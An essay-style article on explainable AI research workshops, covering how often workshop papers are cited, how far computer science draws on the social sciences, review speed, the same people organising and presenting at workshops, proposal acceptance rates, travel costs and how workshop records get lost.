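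These examples are successes picked with hindsight, so a fairer check is to start from the influential papers and see where they first appeared. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022 and listed the ten computer-science papers that computer scientists in the field cited most. Lipton's paper isn't among them. Eight of the ten appeared at major conferences or in journals, and one, by Doshi-Velez and Kim, was a preprint. The other, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, popularised the simple gradient version of the saliency map and tied for third place. It appeared in 2014 in the workshop track of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, but that was a general track for less finished papers, not a meeting on explanation.

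It is also hard to credit a workshop with a paper's later influence, because most of these papers were available free on a public preprint server. People may have read Lipton's paper without knowing that he had presented it in New York.

### Are workshop papers cited less?

Bibliometric studies of other fields give some idea of how often workshop papers are cited. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) covers 26,949 papers on language processing that appeared by 2016. By June 2019, about 47 per cent of the workshop papers had ten or more citations, compared with 70 to 80 per cent of papers in journals and at top conferences. Workshop papers did somewhat better than papers at conferences below the top tier. Two workshop papers were among the field's most cited papers of the 2010s, including one on neural machine translation with 1,673 citations.

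These percentages are probably too high for all types of paper, because the data include only papers by people with a Google Scholar profile and at least three papers in the collection. The gap between workshops and top conferences may still be about right. But it doesn't show that papers get fewer readers because they were presented at a workshop, since authors tend to send their strongest work to the top conferences.

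*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) reports a similar pattern for machine-learning papers that a researcher had tried to reproduce. Workshop papers had a lower citation rate, but papers issued only as technical reports did not. One possible reason is that readers think less of a paper whose final version appears at a workshop. The researcher chose many of the papers out of personal interest, so the result may not hold for the whole field. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of workshops on explanation.

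### Do the fields read one another?

ExaCt's organisers had been inviting philosophers and sociologists since at least 2010. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) checked whether ideas from such fields had reached the people building explanations. They used the reading list on the website of that year's IJCAI workshop, whose organisers had asked researchers to contribute to the list. They judged 17 of the 23 articles listed to be research on explainable AI.

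Only one of the 17 articles that Miller and colleagues reviewed had based its method on findings about how people explain things. Four cited relevant social science according to the review's text, but its table implies five. Three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test, and only four of the other 14 included studies with people. The sample is small, and Miller and colleagues had an argument to support, but they hadn't chosen the articles themselves. Twelve years of workshops evidently hadn't made social science a normal part of the work.

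The 2018 survey *Explaining Explanations* contains a similar admission. It describes an earlier analysis of 289 core papers and the 12,412 papers citing them, which found branches of psychology and social science that the survey had not identified as related.

Since then the fields have come closer together. Jacovi assigned each author to the field of most of their papers and found that the share of papers with authors from at least two fields has grown clearly over the years, if one treats 2016 as an outlier. Within explainable AI, computer scientists also cite psychology papers more often than psychologists cite computer science papers, which suggests that the computer scientists are learning something from psychology.

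But computer scientists' reading is narrow. In Jacovi's data, 44.4 per cent of their citations to law went to one paper, *Accountable Algorithms*, and 32 per cent of their citations to philosophy went to ten works. One of the ten was Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, whose account of explanation Miller and colleagues had advised the field to abandon. Human-computer interaction seems to have become more isolated. In *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, Chen (2023) looked at papers from three of its leading conferences between 2010 and 2020 and found that a smaller share of the citations to the more recent papers came from outside the field.

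None of this shows what workshops did, since DARPA's funding, European law or the growth of the subject as a whole may have made cross-field papers more common. Finding out would require attendance records by discipline, which no workshop series on explanation appears to publish. Some attendance figures must exist, because IJCAI asks workshop proposers for the approximate attendance at earlier workshops, if they have it.

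The organisers of the 2020 IJCAI Workshop on XAI invited Shane Mueller to talk about how physicians explain a changed diagnosis, and Simone Stumpf to talk about how AI and human-computer interaction researchers can build explanations together. The programme doesn't show whether these talks changed anyone's research.

### A second chance for rejected papers

In 2025 the organisers of the IJCAI Workshop on XAI encouraged researchers to submit papers rejected from the main conference's track on human-centred AI. Authors had to include the conference's reviews and could add a short description of their changes. The workshop's committee could then judge whether the authors had dealt with the earlier reviewers' objections.

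There are good reasons to give such papers another chance. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) follows up on the 1,678 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, of which the conference presented 414. Reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with later citations for the accepted papers, and correlated only weakly for the rejected ones. At least 427 of the 1,264 rejected papers later appeared elsewhere, including 72 at AAAI's conference and 33 at ICML.

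Rejected papers are often accepted elsewhere, usually at another conference. No workshop is among the nine venues that took ten or more of them. The study recorded only where each paper ended up, so some may have gone through a workshop first. *Interpretable Active Learning*, a paper from Sydney, took this kind of route to a 2018 conference on fairness and accountability.

Organisers are now trying to make that route easier. The 2025 workshop didn't publish formal proceedings, so authors could submit the same work elsewhere. AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting AI agents, planned a 2026 trial that would let members of a workshop's programme committee ask to review submissions that came from their workshop. Such reviewers know the subject and may already know the paper, but they may also favour it. Nobody seems to have published how many papers have used either route or what became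 of them.

### Quick reviews and familiar names

Workshop reviewing can be very quick. XAILA's committee had about a week between the paper deadline and the decisions. The organisers of the CLEAR-AI Workshop promised at least two reviewers for each paper, while ICLR (2026) gave each workshop proposal at least three reviews. Authors who submitted to the 2025 IJCAI workshop had to be ready to review one or two papers.

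Light review does little harm if everyone treats an accepted paper as an invitation to discuss an idea, but it becomes a problem when the paper appears in formal proceedings and readers assume it was thoroughly checked. XAI4CV's organisers let authors choose between a track with proceedings and one without, which at least makes the difference clear.

Organisers and committee members often present at their own meetings, as they did in Bari. At XCI, a programme committee member wrote one of the four papers, and the invited speaker, Jose Alonso, co-wrote another. Alonso also presented a paper in Bari ten weeks later. Organisers of XAILA co-wrote three of its eight papers. Some people also stay involved for years, such as David Leake, who helped edit ExaCt's proceedings in 2008 and was on the committee of the IJCAI workshop in 2020. Experienced people keep a series going, but they may also go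 on choosing topics they already like.

The IJCAI series suggests that new organisers can take over a workshop. None of its five organisers in 2020 is among the five listed for the 2026 IJCAI-ECAI Workshop on XAI. Four of the new organisers had papers at the 2020 meeting.

The same themes recur even when different people organise the workshops. Kirsch complained in 2017 that researchers ignored users, and the organisers of the 2026 meeting on explanation content still worried that the content might not be relevant to users. In the call for the *4th Workshop on Explainable and Ethical AI jointly with ICPR'2026*, Bourqui (2026) justified holding a workshop at ICPR, a pattern-recognition conference, partly by noting that many top conferences already had workshops in the field. A new audience can justify a familiar theme, but it also leads people to write the same introduction many times. The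 2025 IJCAI organisers asked that surveys offer more than another description of existing techniques.

### Rooms, fares and lost websites

Conferences receive far more workshop proposals than they have rooms for. ICML received 247 for 2026, up from about 150 the year before. The table also gives figures for NeurIPS, ICLR and three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) that select their workshops together. ACL's *2025 *CL Workshops* describes that joint selection.

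| Conference | Year | Proposals | Workshops accepted | Workshops per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22 |
| ICML | 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18 |
| ICLR | 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30 |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2025 | 139 | 77 | 55 |

Conferences choose some workshops for reasons other than quality. The language-processing conferences asked organisers with similar proposals to merge, and ten proposals became five workshops. Where organisers declined, the chairs accepted only one workshop on the topic, even when they saw no meaningful difference in quality. ICLR's chairs tried to keep the same topics, speakers and organisers from recurring too often, and NeurIPS allowed each organiser at most two proposals. These rules limit repetition and keep workshops from being run by the same few people, but they can also end a useful series. None of these conferences gives separate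 figures for workshops on explanation.

Travel costs can keep people away from workshops. IJCAI required its 2026 workshops to be fully in person, and NeurIPS doesn't pay the travel costs of workshop organisers or speakers. The expense is hardest on doctoral students and on researchers from outside AI, whose departments may see little reason to pay for a trip to an AI conference. HCI International let people join its workshop online for 95 dollars, or for free if they had registered for the conference. Online meetings are cheaper, but they can reduce contact between participants. At the 2020 IJCAI meeting, the two programmes ran at different times for different continents, so participants on opposite sides of the Atlantic probably had less contact than they would have had in person.

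A workshop's record can easily disappear after the event. In 2017, the IJCAI reading list that Miller and colleagues used was on a personal home page at the internet provider EarthLink, where it could last only as long as someone kept the account. Formal proceedings are much safer. Anyone can still read the four XCI papers because the Association for Computational Linguistics published them. But formal publication may prevent authors from submitting the same paper to a conference, and a workshop that publishes informally to keep that option open leaves a weaker record.

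An index of preprints, like those of the ICML workshops, avoids this conflict because the papers stay available without counting as formally published, but it leaves out the discussions. AAAI published a report summarizing its workshops in Singapore in January 2026. Nobody published a similar report for Bari.

### Conferences, journals and main tracks

Since 2023, researchers have also had a conference devoted entirely to the subject. ATB's *4th World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* announced a three-day meeting in July 2026 on technical methods and the ethical, psychological, social and legal sides of explanation. Lawyers and engineers who would otherwise go to separate workshops can meet there. The call that GDR IASIS circulated set a paper deadline of 1 February, five months before the meeting, which is a somewhat longer wait than for Bari.

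A separate conference can't replace workshops entirely, because the people who attend it already care about explanation. At ICML, someone who came to present faster training methods can walk into an interpretability workshop out of curiosity. But ICML holds most of its workshops after the main conference, when many people have gone home.

Journals suit work that needs space. Miller could hardly have fitted his survey of how people explain things, one of the ten most cited papers in Jacovi's list, into a ten-page workshop paper. A main conference track gives a paper the largest audience and a stricter review, but its reviewers would probably have rejected Lipton's paper or the one by Baum, Köhl and Schmidt for lack of results.

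Researchers can present the same work at both a conference and a workshop. The organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop in Seoul accepted unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS, and papers that ICML had already accepted for its main conference. An author with an ICML paper could present it to the whole conference and then discuss it with specialists at the workshop a few days later.
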